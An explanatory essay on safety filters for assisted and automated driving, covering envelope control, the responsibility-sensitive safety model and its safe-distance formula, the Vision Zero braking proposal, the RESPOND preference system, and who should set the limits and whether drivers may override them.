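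To test the system, researchers connected a real steering wheel and pedals to a simulator and generated 100 random traffic scenarios, including a left turn across traffic and an overtaking manoeuvre. The drivers deliberately made dangerous inputs that would have caused crashes, and the system prevented every crash. One driver accelerated into a junction while other cars were crossing. The system stopped the car, let the others go by and allowed the driver to merge when a gap appeared. Later it braked to avoid a slower car, then let the driver overtake once the oncoming traffic had passed.

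These results show that the planner can correct very bad driving when it has good information. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the method takes the positions and likely movements of other vehicles as given, and because tests with people who crash on purpose can't show whether a driver with a reasonable plan would find the system intrusive. The racing study *Safety with Agency* tested a filter with many more people, but racing drivers accept smaller margins than people in traffic.

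Schwarting and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which drivers approved of a surprising amount of intervention as long as they achieved their high-level goals. This suggests that a driver may not mind the filter correcting the car's path if they still get past the lorry, but will probably mind being kept behind it.

### Envelope control

Envelope control also leaves the driver alone inside a safe region, but defines that region by two sets of limits. One keeps the car from skidding, and the other keeps it clear of obstacles and the edges of the road. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 conference paper by Schwarting and colleagues, describes a version by Erlien and colleagues that adjusts only the steering. This version keeps the sideways force at the front wheels as close as possible to what the driver asked for, and assumes the car's speed is constant.

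If a lorry blocks the lane and oncoming traffic fills the other one, no steering command is safe, so a safety filter also needs to be able to brake. Schwarting and colleagues included braking for this reason, though it makes the calculation harder and removes the guarantee of finding the best solution.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

How much room a filter should leave depends on what other drivers might do. If it allowed for everything they could possibly do, it would never let the car drive, since a car on a busy motorway can't stop nearby cars from hitting it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident. The three work at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, expresses the legal duty to take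 reasonable care in mathematical terms.

The model formalises five rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or assume that others will give way. A driver should also take care where the view is limited and avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the model considers a bad but reasonable case. The car ahead brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The following driver takes ρ seconds to respond and accelerates during that time, then brakes at a rate that the model requires as a minimum. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the safe distance is

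d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

or zero if the result is negative. Here b_rear is the minimum braking of the rear car and b_front the maximum braking of the front car. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_rear or harder after the response time, until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead. The distance must become unsafe before any collision, and the required braking from that moment is enough to prevent the collision. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe during the drive. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_front or reverses.

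The result depends heavily on the parameters. The table uses invented values for two cars travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 2 m/s² during that time.

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 77 m | 2.6 s |
| 7 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m | 1.6 s |
| 5 m/s² | Unlimited | 133 m | 4.4 s |

The driver who keeps a 2-second gap is too close in the top row and comfortably safe in the second. If the model sets no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, it treats that car as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would make normal traffic impossible.

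They offer a proof because they consider road tests hopeless for this purpose. To show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, engineers would need to drive it about 30 billion miles, and they would have to start again after every change to the software. This is a good argument against relying on mileage alone, but the proof still depends on its assumptions being true, and it can't show whether people will tolerate the distances it requires cars to keep.

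### The same rules with a human driver

*Vision Zero*, by the same researchers, applies the 2017 model for self-driving cars to a human driver. It starts from a flaw in emergency braking systems, which act on time-to-collision. This time is very long when two cars travel at nearly the same speed. If a car is doing 36 km/h and is 3 centimetres behind one that is 0.01 m/s slower, the time-to-collision is 3 seconds, so a system with a 2-second threshold would do nothing. Time-to-collision doesn't account for what would happen if the front car braked.

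The proposed system starts braking as soon as the distance becomes unsafe, and increases the braking gradually to avoid jolting the driver. It stops braking when the distance is safe again, the car has stopped, or the driver switches the system off.

Making the system brake more gently for comfort makes it intervene more often, because gentler braking requires a longer safe distance. The paper's formulas can be used to calculate how much longer. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 5 m/s², and there is no response time. If the rear car brakes at its full 5 m/s² immediately, the safe distance is 34 metres, so the system would not override a driver who keeps a 1.2-second headway. If its braking builds up by 2 m/s² each second, the safe distance is 70 metres, and the system would override even a driver who keeps a 2-second headway.

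Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed the system, estimate from what existing sensors can detect that it would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. They compare this with a study of real crashes by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The 99% estimate depends on drivers leaving the system on. The developers expect nearly everyone to do so, as with electronic stability control, which prevents skids and which most drivers never notice. But stability control acts only when a car is close to skidding, whereas a distance rule affects anyone who follows closely on a busy road.

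### Preferences below a risk threshold

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets learned preferences affect its driving only when the risk is low. The system drives a simulated car by itself, using stored experience, fixed rules and a large language model. It calculates a risk between 0 and 1 for the vehicles in front and behind, based on a driver model by Kolekar and colleagues (2020), and takes the higher value. If that value is 0.75 or above, the system ignores the driver's preferences and either repeats an action that has worked in the same situation before or lets the language model choose among actions that the rules permit.

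Below 0.75, the learned style takes priority. A person watches the car, sees each proposed action and can suggest another. If the person prefers to accelerate at a moment of low risk, the system stores a general rule, such as accelerating whenever the risk in front is under 0.6. Twenty such steps were enough for the system to learn a sporty style.

Chen and colleagues write that preferences never override safety-critical responses under this design. That may be true of each decision, but the sporty style made driving less safe overall on a simulated four-lane motorway. The standard system averaged 16.9 m/s and completed every 30-second episode without a collision. With the sporty style, it averaged 19.4 m/s and completed 80% of episodes without a collision.

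A likely reason is that a preference applied at low risk affects how the car enters the next risky situation. A car that accelerates at a risk of 0.7 may pass 0.75 too fast for any of the remaining actions to prevent a crash. The system also decides only once a second, and the sporty car covers about 19 metres in that time. The headway filter reduces this problem by limiting how quickly the margin may shrink, so it starts to act well before the boundary. RESPOND's threshold also ignores vehicles to the side, though separate rules can block a lane change towards one.

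Other systems show the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues report that PADriver, which was trained in three styles, avoided collisions in 97% of episodes in its slow style, 83% in normal and 57% in fast. The sporty version of RESPOND was about as safe as PADriver's normal style and slightly slower. The threshold may still have prevented some crashes, but Chen and colleagues did not test the sporty style without it.

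### Who sets the limit

Someone has to choose the numbers in every filter, such as T in the headway filter or b_front in responsibility-sensitive safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what road users may assume about one another. Someone who brakes for a deer relies on the driver behind to have left enough room, but has no say in what that driver considers enough. The values could differ for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars that react faster than people. Mobileye would benefit commercially from a legal standard based on its own model, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

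Unlike a regulator, a manufacturer knows how large its sensors' errors can be and how quickly its brakes respond, but it also wants to please its customers. Tesla's fastest speed profile, which some drivers said could exceed the speed limit, suggests that a manufacturer may set a loose limit if it decides alone. Drivers know whether they are tired or carrying a heavy load, but the risk they choose also falls on other people.

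These roles can be combined. For instance, the law might require a headway of at least 1.2 seconds, and the manufacturer might add 0.3 seconds to allow for sensor errors. The driver could then choose any headway of 1.5 seconds or more, so a preference could make the car more cautious than the limit but never less.

Traffic rules are harder to treat this way, because good drivers sometimes break them. Schwarting and colleagues make the speed limit a fixed constraint, so a driver halfway past a lorry couldn't briefly exceed it to get back into the lane sooner. Nguyen and colleagues instead let their language model make a temporary exception to the rule against crossing a solid yellow line, so that the car can get round the open car door. This is closer to how people drive, but the limit then depends on the model's judgement in each case and is no longer guaranteed.

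### Whether the driver may override it

*Vision Zero* proposes a system with an off switch, intended for the few people who want full control, for example in competitive driving. A stronger reason to let drivers override the system is that sensors miss things. It would also be hard to justify holding the driver of a Level 2 car legally responsible if the driver couldn't overrule it.

However, people also resist systems that are right, as in the emergencies de Winter described. An override may also be unintentional. If fully pressing the accelerator could override the filter, the driver in the Texas crash would have overridden it, and he said he had passed out.

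A designer could set different rules for different overrides. A driver needs no permission to brake harder than the filter requires. Accelerating towards a car ahead could require a separate, deliberate action, such as pressing a button, since a driver who wants a shorter gap has time to do that. A driver who swerves to avoid a ladder in the lane has no time for a separate action and can only turn the wheel hard, but a driver who wakes with a start may do the same.
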